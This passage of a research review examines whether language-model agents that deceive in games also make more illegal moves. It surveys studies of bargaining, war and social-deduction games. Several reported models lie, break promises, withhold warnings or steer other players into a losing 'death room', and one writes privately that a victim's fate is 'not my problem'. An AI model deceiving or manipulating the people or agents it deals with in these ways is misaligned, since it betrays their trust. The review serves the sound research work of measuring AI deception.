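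Military defeats avoid part of this problem, because the loser can see tanks attacking its base. Ricci found no concessions in the losers' last messages in those matches, but there were only four, and a loser can fail to concede without bluffing.

A keyword list can also miss deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examined 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2. A language model classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, or vague and noncommittal talk, and only 2.2% as falsehoods. Its labels agreed with human judgements on 86% of a sample of 50 statements. Evasive statements rarely contain words like "crush" or "surrender". Some of them may have been vague without any intention to mislead, so this method could also overcount deception.

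### Silence about the silo

Ricci also compared each message with the actions its sender took in the same turn. When players built a silo, which they need to launch the bomb, 14% of their messages mentioned anything nuclear. When they produced tanks, 41% mentioned it. Players announced 22% of attacks and 48% of launches.

A player has good reason to hide a silo, because a single hit destroys an unfinished one and even a finished one is vulnerable to tanks. Announcing a launch does not hurt the player, since the opponent would only read the message on the next turn and a successful bomb ends the match before then. The pattern is what we would expect from a player that conceals information when it matters.

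But it also fits a player that reports whatever seems most important. A launch is the most dramatic action in the match, so it would be odd not to mention it. Ricci therefore gives more weight to the comparison with tanks and attacks, which are as routine as building a silo. The gap with tanks is large, but the gap with attacks is less certain because there were only 112 silo builds. For a sample of that size, a measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 22%.

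Forgetfulness also remains possible, because a low rate of disclosure can occur without deception. Of the 86 messages that players sent after losing a drone, only 25 (29%) mentioned the loss. The opponent had shot the drone down and already knew, so leaving it out could not have hidden the loss.

In 36% of the turns with a new silo, the message was calm or about the economy, such as "peaceful development continues". Ricci calls this "deceptive calm". But 33% of attacks also came with a calm message, so the tone was not specific to silos. Such a message could mislead an opponent, but showing that the deception was intentional would require evidence that the model chose the message because of the silo.

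### Do the models that bluff break more rules?

All five correlations Ricci tested concern winning, and he does not compare illegal actions with threats. He does name the models with the highest and lowest rates of threats or boasts among their late messages in matches they lost.

| Model | Matches lost | Late losing messages with a threat or boast | Illegal-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 7 of 9 | About half | 5.6% |
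| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 15 | About half | 5.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 2 of 10 | Almost none | 4.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 4 of 5 | Almost none | 6.4% |

MiMo and DeepSeek had a combined illegal-action rate of 5.6%, which lies between the individual rates of Gemini Flash and Qwen and is close to their combined rate of 5.4%. Both combined rates use action counts estimated from each model's average per match. If a single tendency to cheat produced both behaviours, MiMo and DeepSeek should have had a higher rate than both of the other models.

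This comparison can rule out only a strong link. Even if illegal actions occurred independently of each other, the margin of error on the difference would be about two percentage points, so the models that often made threats could have a true illegal-action rate roughly 40% higher than the others. The real margin is wider because illegal actions occur in runs. *Legal Is Not Good* gives the same warning about its own figures, which are also calculated as if each decision were independent.

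The threat rates are even less certain, because with one message per turn, Gemini Flash could have sent at most eight late messages in its two defeats, and Qwen at most 16 in its four. The four models also have the most extreme values on one measure, some of them possibly by chance. Their figures are evidence that a high rate of illegal actions does not identify a bluffer, but they cannot show that illegal actions and bluffing are unrelated.

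### What the public replays could test

Ricci has published all 54 replays, which record the board, each player's view, the actions and the messages for every turn. A better analysis would compare how often the same model takes illegal actions in turns when it sends a misleading message and in turns when it doesn't. This would remove the effect of differences between models, such as how often they build.

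The first step would be to replace the keywords with checks against the board. For example, the replay should show whether a claim to have 25 units of uranium is true. Researchers could also check whether each illegal build order was for a square marked as out of view, and whether each missing unit had been destroyed, produced that turn or invented. These checks would sort the 170 fog and state errors by cause much better than the engine's messages do.

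The comparison also has to account for the type of turn. Building a silo requires a building order, and these orders fail unusually often, so turns with a new silo might contain more illegal actions for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Late turns could also produce a misleading correlation if players both make more threats and face more complicated boards. One solution is to shuffle the messages many times among turns by the same model, at the same stage of the game and with the same types of action. If misleading messages and illegal actions coincide more often in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions, chance is an unlikely explanation.

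The replays contain enough data to find a large effect but probably not a small one. There were about 2,000 player turns, and at most 15% of them contained an illegal action. Of the 112 silo builds, about 40 came with a calm message and 16 with a message that mentioned something nuclear. At the overall rate, we would expect about six of the builds with calm messages and two of those with nuclear messages to contain an illegal action. If calm messages doubled the risk, that would add only six cases. The sample of attacks is larger. Since players could take no more than three actions per turn, the 829 attacks must have been spread over at least 277 turns, of which about 90 would have had a calm message and 60 an announcement.

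Ceasefires provide a more direct test, because an attack during one is both an illegal action and a breach of an agreement. Players had few chances to break one, since they accepted only three ceasefires, each lasting three turns. The published list of rejection reasons has no entry for such attacks, so at most seven of the 295 illegal actions, those listed under "other", could have been attempts to break a ceasefire.

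Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, show how a future study could record this evidence from the start. In their version of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, the record of each decision links the player's speech and vote to any invalid output, retry or substituted action. A separate program keeps a running estimate of the other players' roles, based only on what the player making the decision could know. Researchers can then see whether an odd vote went against the available evidence. Gao and colleagues do not treat every such vote as a mistake, because a werewolf may vote against a teammate to look innocent.

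Their agents made too few errors to answer the question. In one set of 200 games, the software had to substitute a legal action in only 28 of 11,724 decisions, or 0.24%. Ricci's game produces many more illegal actions, but his description of the replays does not mention the models' private reasoning. Researchers could fill this gap in new matches by asking the model, in a separate call after each reply, which squares it can see and whether it expects its actions to succeed. *Instrumenting Failure* also puts its questions about beliefs after the action, so they cannot influence it. If a model had just ordered a building on a square that it correctly reported as out of view, a false belief would be an unlikely cause. If it also reported that it expected the order to fail, the next step would be to examine its message to the opponent.

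## Bargaining and social games that score both lying and valid output

Ricci reports threat rates for only four models, too few to show whether models that bluff also break more rules. In the bargaining benchmark *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models from 2025 negotiate cases from a business-school course, and scored every model on both lying and the validity of its final output.

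In one case, a recruiter and a job candidate bargain over seven terms, including salary, bonus, start date and location. Each side has private instructions with what the terms are worth to it and what it would get by walking away. They exchange messages for up to six rounds. If they agree, each submits the contract in JSON, and the software calculates both payoffs. If the contracts differ or break a fixed rule of the case, such as a cap on the bonus, there is no deal and each side gets its walk-away value.

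In the second case, an inventor licenses a product to a firm, and in the third, a homeowner haggles with a contractor over a single price. Each model played every other model six times in each role, which makes 432 negotiations across the three cases.

### What counts as a lie

GPT-5 judged the transcripts. It saw both sides' instructions but not which models were negotiating. It counted a lie each time a negotiator invented a fact (such as an order from a boss), misstated its own private situation or misstated a fixed rule. The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, so a message with three invented facts adds three lies.

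These instructions don't count an offer that breaks a rule, faulty arithmetic, or a final contract that differs from the last proposal as a lie. This separates errors from lies better than the Diplomacy measure of broken promises, which rejected orders can inflate. But a poor grasp of the rules can still raise the lie rate, because a candidate that overlooks the cap on bonuses and tells the recruiter there is none gets the same mark as one that says so knowing about the cap.

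Newer tests are designed to remove this overlap. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model first answers a neutral question about the relevant fact. Only the cases it answers correctly count towards its deception rate, and an honest control condition shows how often it makes false claims anyway. *DecepEval* (2026) pairs a neutral and a tempting version of each of 1,532 tasks. If a model errs only because the task is hard, it should err about equally often in both versions. The study tested nine models and found that temptation raised deception even in those that rarely deceived without it.

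The judge is another source of error. Zhu and colleagues had eight models judge the same negotiations, and the models agreed only weakly on lies (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts came closest to those of two human annotators on 96 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.76. Three of the other judges had correlations below 0.25. The two GPT judges also found about six more lies per 100 messages in GPT models than the other judges did. That difference is too small to explain the largest gaps between models but large enough to change the order of models with similar rates.

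### What counts as valid output

PieArena counts final output as valid if the software can read it and it fits the required format without repair. This measures malformed output, not illegal moves. PieArena has no illegal-move rate because it doesn't count illegal offers made during negotiation, and it includes illegal final contracts in the total of failed deals without separating them from walkouts and mismatched contracts.

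Zhu and colleagues also record how often a model accepts a deal that is legal but worth less to it than walking away. For deals with several terms, they check whether the model correctly calculated the deal's value to itself. The table gives the results for models without extra planning software.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Invalid final output | Deals worse than walking away | Own payoff miscalculated |
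|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 1.2% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.9 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 38.1% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 31.7% | 0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 1.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 22.6 | 21.9% | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| o4-mini | 19.7 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 88.0% |
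| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 0.2% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 0% | 2.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 5.8 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro lied about three and a half times as often as Grok 4, though both nearly always produced valid output. GPT-5.2 was among the models that lied most often, but it never produced an invalid final output.

The two Claude models had the most invalid output. Zhu and colleagues read the failures and found that the models often added reflections or explanations around an otherwise correct contract. Opus 4.5 still closed a deal in 93.5% of its negotiations, so the software could usually repair this output. Under a stricter harness, Opus 4.5 could have lost nearly a third of its deals for the same reason.

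The bad deals also look like mistakes. Four models accepted a deal worse than walking away at least 2% of the time, and the same four most often miscalculated their own payoff. Nearly all of these deals came from the cases with several terms, where a negotiator has to add up their values. If the models had been accepting deals recklessly or just to reach an agreement, they should also have accepted bad prices in the contractor case, but they rarely did.

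A high deal rate can hide differences between agents. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents in price negotiations against a simulated counterpart whose private limits the researchers could see. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how well they followed instructions and how much value they captured.

### Do the models that lie more produce more invalid output?

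Zhu and colleagues do not report how lie rate and share of invalid output are related, so we calculated this from their results. We ranked the 13 models on each measure, with tied models sharing a rank, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the orders are identical, and 0 would mean there is no relationship.

| Models included | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.48 |
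| Without the two Claude models | 0.50 |
| Without the four Grok models | −0.17 |

The correlation across all 13 models is moderate. If lying and invalid output were unrelated, and the models were independent of each other, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 9% of the time. The correlation doesn't depend on the Claude models, even though they had by far the most invalid output.

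The relationship depends on the four Grok models, which had the lowest lie rates and almost no invalid output. xAI trained all four, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Among the other nine models, the relationship is slightly negative and too weak to mean much.

The ranking also exaggerates small differences. Ten of the 13 models produced invalid output at most 2.2% of the time, or fewer than ten times in 432 negotiations. A rank correlation treats the difference between 0% and 0.2% much like the difference between 22% and 32%.

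Zhu and colleagues narrowed the range further by screening 326 models. Each had to walk away six times out of six when no acceptable deal existed, and then reach a legal and profitable contract six times out of six in another case. Only 20 passed both tests, although the team later added some newer models. This screening excluded most models with a weak grasp of the rules, so a link between lying and rule-breaking could exist among those models without appearing in the results. The correlation also concerns malformed output, so it could not establish a link between lying and illegal moves.

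### Changes within the same model

Comparing each model with itself across cases avoids the problem of related models. The three models that produced a lot of invalid output all lied more in the single-price case than in the cases with several terms, but their output was also valid more often in the single-price case.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, several terms | Lies per 100 messages, price only | Invalid output, several terms | Invalid output, price only |
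|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3 | 50.4 | 50.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.4 | 36.2 | 44.6% | 5.9% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 13.9 | 39.9 | 32.5% | 0% |

Each change has its own plausible cause. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price encourages lies because most arguments rely on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival quotes. A contract with one number is easier to format than one with seven terms. If a general disregard for rules caused both behaviours, they should have risen and fallen together.

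Adding planning software raised valid output but did not consistently reduce lying. In a second set of negotiations, each model wrote private notes before every message. One module tracked the offers and the counterpart's likely priorities, and another planned the next step. Valid output rose from 61.9% to 72.0% for Sonnet 4.5, from 68.3% to 74.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 78.1% to 83.0% for ERNIE 4.5. Lies per 100 messages fell from 26.8 to 19.1 for Opus 4.5, stayed at 31.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 22.6 to 27.2 for ERNIE 4.5.

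GPT-4.1's output was about 99% valid with or without the modules, but its lie rate rose from 32.9 to 45.7 with them. The planning prompt included instructions to anchor early offers and give reasons that strengthen their credibility. GPT-4.1 may have complied by inventing reasons, although the study did not test this. The modules also made some models less accurate with numbers. Sonnet 4.5 calculated its own payoff correctly in 80% of deals without the modules and 57% with them.

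### What a lie was worth

Negotiators that lied more than their counterpart got a slightly larger share of the gains from the deal. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a gap of one lie per message goes with an extra 3.23 percentage points, and a gap of one standard deviation (0.575 lies per message) with an extra 1.86. If both sides send six messages and one of them tells a single extra lie, the expected difference is about half a percentage point.

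The estimate adjusts for the identity of both models, so it doesn't just reflect better negotiators lying more often. It may still not measure the effect of lying, because a negotiator in a strong position might have more chances to make a false claim. It also covers only successful deals in the cases with several terms, 3,270 of the 3,744 planned negotiations. If lies caused some of the others to fail, the estimate doesn't account for those failures.

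The difference in output validity was not clearly related to the share of the gains (0.46 points per unit, p = 0.65). Lying may help a model a little, but there is no sign that sending a badly formatted contract does, as we would expect if invalid output were a mistake.

### Format errors and rule violations in the tournament

*MINDGAMES* records errors in games where players can deceive each other, but it does not score lies. The tournament drew 944 agents from 76 teams and produced 29,571 games over an open first stage and a controlled final stage. The agents played Colonel Blotto, Codenames, the prisoner's dilemma and Secret Mafia. In Secret Mafia, two of six players are secretly mafia and choose a victim each night. Everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect during the day. A doctor can protect a player at night, and a detective can investigate one.

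The table shows how many games contained an error and how those failures divide between unreadable replies and rule violations.

| Game | Stage | Games with an error | Unreadable | Rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | First | 16.5% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Colonel Blotto | Final | 8.5% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Codenames | First | 85.4% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Codenames | Final | 38.6% | 0% | 100% |
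| Secret Mafia | First | 77.9% | 82.6% | 17.3% |
| Secret Mafia | Final | 50.3% | 79.7% | 20.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both | 0% | None recorded | None recorded |

The remaining 6% of first-stage failures in Codenames were games that reached the turn limit.

In Colonel Blotto, illegal troop allocations fell from about 6% of games to under 1%, while unreadable replies fell only from about 10% to 8%. The final-stage errors are not very representative of agents in general, because one agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, and those forfeits make up about 60% of all final-stage games with an error.

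Every recorded error in the final stage of Codenames was an illegal clue. A player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find secret words on the board, and the clue may not contain any word on the board. An illegal clue could give the answer away, so unlike most illegal moves in chess, it would be very useful if it were accepted. But it loses the game at once, so players have no motive to give one. Among the three highest-ranked small-model agents, the share of games lost this way ranged from 6% to 25%. The agent that lost 25% used code to check its clues, so its errors are hard to explain as a deliberate strategy.

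*MINDGAMES* attributes the errors in Secret Mafia to agents that lost track of the game and, for example, protected a player who had already been eliminated. But the paper's breakdown classifies about 80% of the final-stage failures as unreadable replies. An agent can write an unreadable vote while knowing who is still alive, so only a minority of these failures are clear evidence of this kind of poor belief tracking.

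### How default moves change the record

Because the software turns invalid choices in the prisoner's dilemma into "cooperate", errors can make an agent look more trustworthy than it is.

In the tournament's version, three players talk and then each chooses whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two. A game lasts five rounds, so each player makes ten choices. Suppose an agent plays 100 games, and so makes 1,000 choices. It promises to cooperate every time but intends to defect in 600 of them. Suppose also that 20% of its choices are invalid, whether it intends to cooperate or defect.

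| | Intended | Valid | Invalid, replaced with "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Defect | 600 | 480 | 120 |

The log contains 320 + 80 + 120 = 520 acts of cooperation, a measured rate of 52%, although the agent meant to cooperate only 40% of the time. Its measured broken-promise rate is 48% instead of 60%. The errors therefore make this agent look more honest than an agent with the same intentions that makes no errors.

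More generally, if an agent intends to cooperate with probability c and a share e of its choices are invalid, the measured rate is

c(1 − e) + e.

If a game records invalid choices as cooperation by default, an agent that always meant to defect but made invalid choices 30% of the time would seem to cooperate 30% of the time. Among agents with similar intentions, those that made more errors would appear to cooperate more. A researcher could wrongly conclude that error-prone agents are more willing to cooperate, or miss a real link between errors and betrayal because the default hides it.

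The default also changes the scores. A player who defects against a cooperator earns five points, and the cooperator earns none. If the software replaces that defection with cooperation, each player earns three.

Researchers can correct this because *MINDGAMES* keeps the original text of invalid actions in its public logs. They could count the invalid choices and restore the agent's intended choice where the text still shows it. If only the error rate *e* is known and errors are equally common for both choices, the intended rate is (measured rate − *e*) / (1 − *e*). In the example, the intended rate is (0.52 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.40.

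Errors in Secret Mafia have nearly the opposite effect. The software silently corrects invalid actions by the doctor and the detective, but it eliminates a player who submits two invalid votes in a row. A mafia player removed this way can no longer lie. If two mafia players each lie once a day, but one lasts four days and the other only one, counting lies per game would make the first look four times as deceptive. Games cut short by errors averaged fewer than three turns, compared with the normal eight to 12. Counting lies per message would remove much of this distortion, but not all of it if agents lie more as suspicion grows.

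Some mafia agents also revealed their roles unintentionally. One team's simplest agent often put private information about its role into its public messages, which the team fixed by having the model reason in a separate block that the harness did not pass on. Without the fix, the agent would have seemed honest because it failed to keep its reasoning private. Several teams also reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia, which *MINDGAMES* attributes to training that rewards truthfulness. The teams did not measure how often this reluctance occurred, so its frequency can't be compared with their error rates.

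## Lying when every move is legal

In Diplomacy, a rejected order can look like a betrayal, and in bargaining, a negotiator that misreads a rule may misstate it without meaning to deceive. Controlled experiments remove most of this ambiguity by offering only a few simple, legal actions. If an agent announces one action and takes another, the mismatch can't be due to the game rejecting its move.

### Warning other players or letting them walk into danger

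In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is the "death room". Only one player, the informed agent, learns which room is the death room. The agents exchange messages for 35 seconds and then have 35 more seconds to vote for a room. An agent alone in a food room scores two points. Two agents in the same food room score one point each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses a point.

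Eight models from 2026 each played the informed agent in 49 games against a balanced mix of the others. The prompt gave them the goal of maximising their score and did not mention deception. Three language models labelled every message without access to the sender's role or the location of the death room, and fixed rules combined the labels with the votes.

A game counted as deceptive if the informed agent steered another player towards the death room, made a false statement, falsely offered to take the death room itself, or withheld what it knew. Withholding meant staying silent or agreeing to someone else's plan that put a player in the death room. Games with both honest and deceptive acts counted as neither.

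| Informed model | Deceptive games | Steering, false statement or false offer | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 51% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 35% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 0% |

The share of games counted as deceptive depends heavily on the definition. Across all models, it was 73%, but it falls to 42% without the withholding category. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements. Steering could sound fair. In one game, Claude Opus 5 proposed that each player take a different room and assigned the death room to someone else. It wrote in its private notes that the victim's fate was "not my problem".

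Some of the withholding may have come from an attempt to obey the rules. The prompt described the death room's location as private knowledge but did not forbid the informed agent from sharing it. Yet in one game Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that revealing it "could be risky/against rules". A model that withholds the location for this reason misleads the other players because it is too careful about the rules, not because it tends to break them.

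When Casey and colleagues changed the prompt to tell all the players that one of them knew the location, Claude Opus 5's share of deceptive games fell from 100% to 18% and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 90% to zero. The rates for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed high. Games in the false-statement category rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal made much less difference. Claude Opus 5's rate fell to 76%, and every other model stayed within ten percentage points of its original rate.

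The game left little room for illegal moves, but a player whose vote failed to register lost a point. The harness accepted votes for 45 seconds after the deadline so that slow models would not be penalized. It also cut messages off at 256 characters. Scoring only the delivered text would have changed the classification of 13 games, ten of them because the other players never saw the part of the message that steered someone into the death room.

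Casey and colleagues counted rejected actions only in a side experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. They shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, at four strengths, and ran 49 games at each. As the strength increased, the share of deceptive games fell from 67% to 35%, 4% and 0%. The platform rejected two, zero, one and zero actions, respectively. Another version of the model, trained to be honest, deceived in 6% of games and had 50 rejected actions, all of them chat messages it sent twice.

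The model's honesty changed greatly while its rejected actions stayed near zero, and the version with by far the most rejections was one of the most honest. Of the five experiments, only this one reports both measures for one model. It can't rule out a link between lying and illegal moves, because a model that only votes once and sends messages has very few chances to make one.

The main weakness of *Four Bridges* is that it covers one game and defines deception broadly. Three people also classified 24 of the playthroughs as honest, deceptive or mixed, and on average they agreed with the automatic method 91% of the time.

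### Promises assigned to the model

How often a player lies depends partly on how often it would gain by lying. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with six simple games for three to five players. They told a model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real action. They repeated this for every distinct combination of announcements, called an announcement profile. Because the payoffs are known, they could calculate for each profile whether the model would gain by breaking its promise if everyone else kept theirs.

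In one game, three players each catch between zero and five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose the model has announced two fish and the other players four each. If the model keeps its promise, the total will be ten and the lake will collapse. If it catches one fish instead, it earns one point and saves the lake for everyone. Shi and colleagues call this a "win-win" lie, as opposed to a "selfish" lie, which benefits the model but harms the group.

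The nine models broke their assigned promises in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 73% of the opportunities for a win-win lie and 38% of those for a selfish one.

The overall lying rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six, and the researchers tried every announcement equally often. A player that ignored its own announcement would therefore break it half the time in the first three games and five-sixths of the time in the others, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was also 66.7%, but it rarely missed a win-win opportunity. A model that picked legal actions at random would have the same expected lying rate, so readers need the share of opportunities taken to distinguish the two.

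A recording error can also look like a lie when every action is legal. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish. In its explanation, it wrote that catching any would violate its promise and that zero was best, but the recorded action was five fish. Either the model contradicted itself or the software recorded the wrong number, but both count as a broken promise. The paper does not explain how the software handled unreadable replies.

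The paper does report that each model answered every question five times and that the most common action counted as its decision. In 22% of Qwen3-30B's cases, no action received more than two of the five votes, so some of its decisions were close to random.

The models seldom described their actions as deception. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. About half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, and only 16% explicitly described breaking a promise or reasoned about it strategically. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoff without reflection. That is plausible, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict without writing it down.

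The most serious weakness is that the model made no promise and misled nobody. The researchers wrote the announcement, and the other players existed only as a line in the prompt. The results show how readily a model departs from a commitment someone else assigned to it, but not how readily it would lead another player to a false belief.

### Planned lies and changes of mind

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. A lie counts as premeditated if the announcement already differs from the plan and the agent then doesn't do what it announced. If the announcement matches the plan but the final action doesn't, the agent changed its mind.

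The table shows results from three of the games when all five agents used the same model. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so ordering the expensive dish pushes part of its cost onto the others. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, at least one player must give up a reward or everyone suffers a large loss. Each figure is a share of all choices.

| Model | Diner's, planned | Diner's, unplanned | Volunteer's, planned | Volunteer's, unplanned | Fishing, planned | Fishing, unplanned |
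|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 27.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.5% | 27.5% | 34.4% | 48.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.2% | 0.2% | 57.2% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.2 planned nearly all of its broken promises in the Diner's Dilemma and almost none in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the second game, an agent that meant to volunteer may reasonably change its mind after hearing someone else offer first, in which case it breaks its promise without having lied.

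Even planned lies don't always exploit other players. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98% of their promises in the Diner's Dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned about 3.0 points each per round. GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and they earned 2.0.

Llama did worse in groups that included other models. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other players' announcements as commitments, which makes it easy to exploit.

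The rates also changed during play. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results. It kept ordering the expensive dish but now usually told the other players that it would.

These agents choose from a list of valid actions, and some models are also told to reply in JSON. The published categories add up to 100% of choices, so there is no separate category for invalid replies.

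The plans are the weakest part of the evidence. The first prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the answers could differ. The harness shows the agent its plan again before the final choice, so an agent that just follows the text in its prompt will appear to have premeditated the lie. The high rates show that the models act consistently with their written plans, but not that they would have formed such plans unprompted.

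### Aggressive negotiation

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether aggression increases deception. In its war game, based on *Risk*, four players compete for 12 territories under fog of war, each with a secret objective to control two of the four regions. Players can negotiate in private, with up to eight messages per conversation, but deals are not binding.

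The researchers added different instructions to the prompts of agents from a pool of six models, using the same 162 starting positions each time. GPT-5.2 read each conversation and the private reasons the agent gave for its messages, then judged whether the agent had been deceptive. A program checked whether players kept their agreements.

| Added instruction | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept | Games won |
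|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 70.6% | 22.2% |
| Negotiate aggressively | 30.3% | 63.9% | 30.9% |
| Seek military support | 22.9% | 69.6% | 30.9% |
| Stay with one partner | 7.4% | 77.0% | 16.7% |
| Deceive when necessary | 83.0% | 62.2% | 32.7% |

The aggressive instruction was to propose deals in the agent's own favour, take risks with ambitious requests and persuade the other side. It did not mention lying, but deception rose by nine percentage points, an increase too large to be chance. Agents told to seek support won just as often with hardly any extra deception, so lying was not the only way to do better.

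Instructing agents to deceive raised deception by 62 points compared with no added instruction, but lowered the share of agreements kept by only eight points. Agents can evidently deceive each other a lot while keeping most of their agreements, for instance by hiding why they want a deal. This is another reason to be careful about using broken promises to measure deception.

Unlike in the other games in this group, models can attempt illegal moves in *Cooperate to Compete*. The harness lists the available types of action, but the model fills in the territory and the number of armies, and it could name a territory that it cannot reach. O'Neill and colleagues do not report the rate of illegal moves under any instruction, so although their results show that aggressive negotiation raises deception, we cannot tell whether it also raises illegal moves. Some agreements may also have failed because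 a promised attack was illegal. This would not affect the deception rate, which is based on the messages and the stated reasons.

The instruction concerned bargaining rather than fighting, so its effect may not carry over to a prompt that tells a model to attack more. The judge, GPT-5.2, could also bias the results. If an aggressive prompt leads an agent to write blunter private reasons, the judge may rate the same message as more deceptive. Its definition of deception also includes hiding important intentions in bad faith, which is hard to separate from ordinary secrecy in a game with secret objectives.

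The missing half of the test, a comparison of illegal-move rates, may be easy to add. The games with no added instruction contain about 23,000 actions, and those with the aggressive instruction contain about 22,000. If the logs include rejected actions and the prompted player took a quarter of all actions, researchers could compare roughly 5,500 actions from each set of games. That would probably be enough to detect a rise in the illegal-move rate from 5% to 6.5%.

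### Do better reasoners lie more?

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2026) compared 18 models in two-player, two-action games. In the main game, the model scores only if both players choose the same action, and its opponent scores only if they choose differently. The model chooses first and sends a message, and then the opponent chooses. A model that has picked A can gain by writing that it picked B, because an opponent that believes the message will choose A.

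Taylor and Bergen compared each message with the model's actual choice and counted a mismatch as a misrepresentation. They ran each condition 144 times per model. In some conditions, lying could not help, either because the payoffs gave no reason to mislead or because the opponent had already chosen. Another condition added a reminder that lying is morally wrong.

All the models misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Confusion is hard to square with that pattern, since a model that mixed up A and B should do so about equally often when the opponent has already moved and a lie can no longer help. Models with stronger reasoning, as measured by questions about cause and effect and puzzles about who is telling the truth, also tended to misrepresent their choices more.

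The main weakness is that the link with reasoning is a correlation across models. Models that reason better also differ in size, age and training, and any of these could affect how often they lie. Many of the models are also old by now, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 family.

Results from newer models only partly fit the pattern. In *Four Bridges*, the two most capable Claude models deceived in every game and the least capable in 59%. Among the GPT-5.6 models, however, the most capable deceived in 90% of games, the middle one in 6%, and the least capable in 49%. In *Cooperate to Compete*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, deceived in 31% of negotiations, compared with 20% for the whole pool on the same starting positions. But it also kept more of its agreements, 78% against 70%.

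A model can appear honest because it reasons too poorly to find a profitable lie. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. It took every win-win opportunity to break its promise in a game about whether to visit a crowded bar, where the better choice is easy to see, but almost none in a game that required it to pick the best of six effort levels. Weak reasoning is a less convincing explanation in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where Qwen3-30B also often kept its promise although the choice is only yes or no. Still, it seems to account for a good part of the model's apparent restraint.

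### Capability as a common cause

If better reasoning helps a model both follow the rules and find useful lies, more capable models will tend to make fewer illegal moves and deceive more often. The two rates will then be negatively correlated across models even if neither behaviour affects the other.

The invented table shows how this could happen. Each model plays 1,000 turns.

| Model | Reasoning score | Turns with an illegal move | Deception in those turns | Deception in other turns |
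|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 120 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 40 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 60 | 40 | 30% | 30% |
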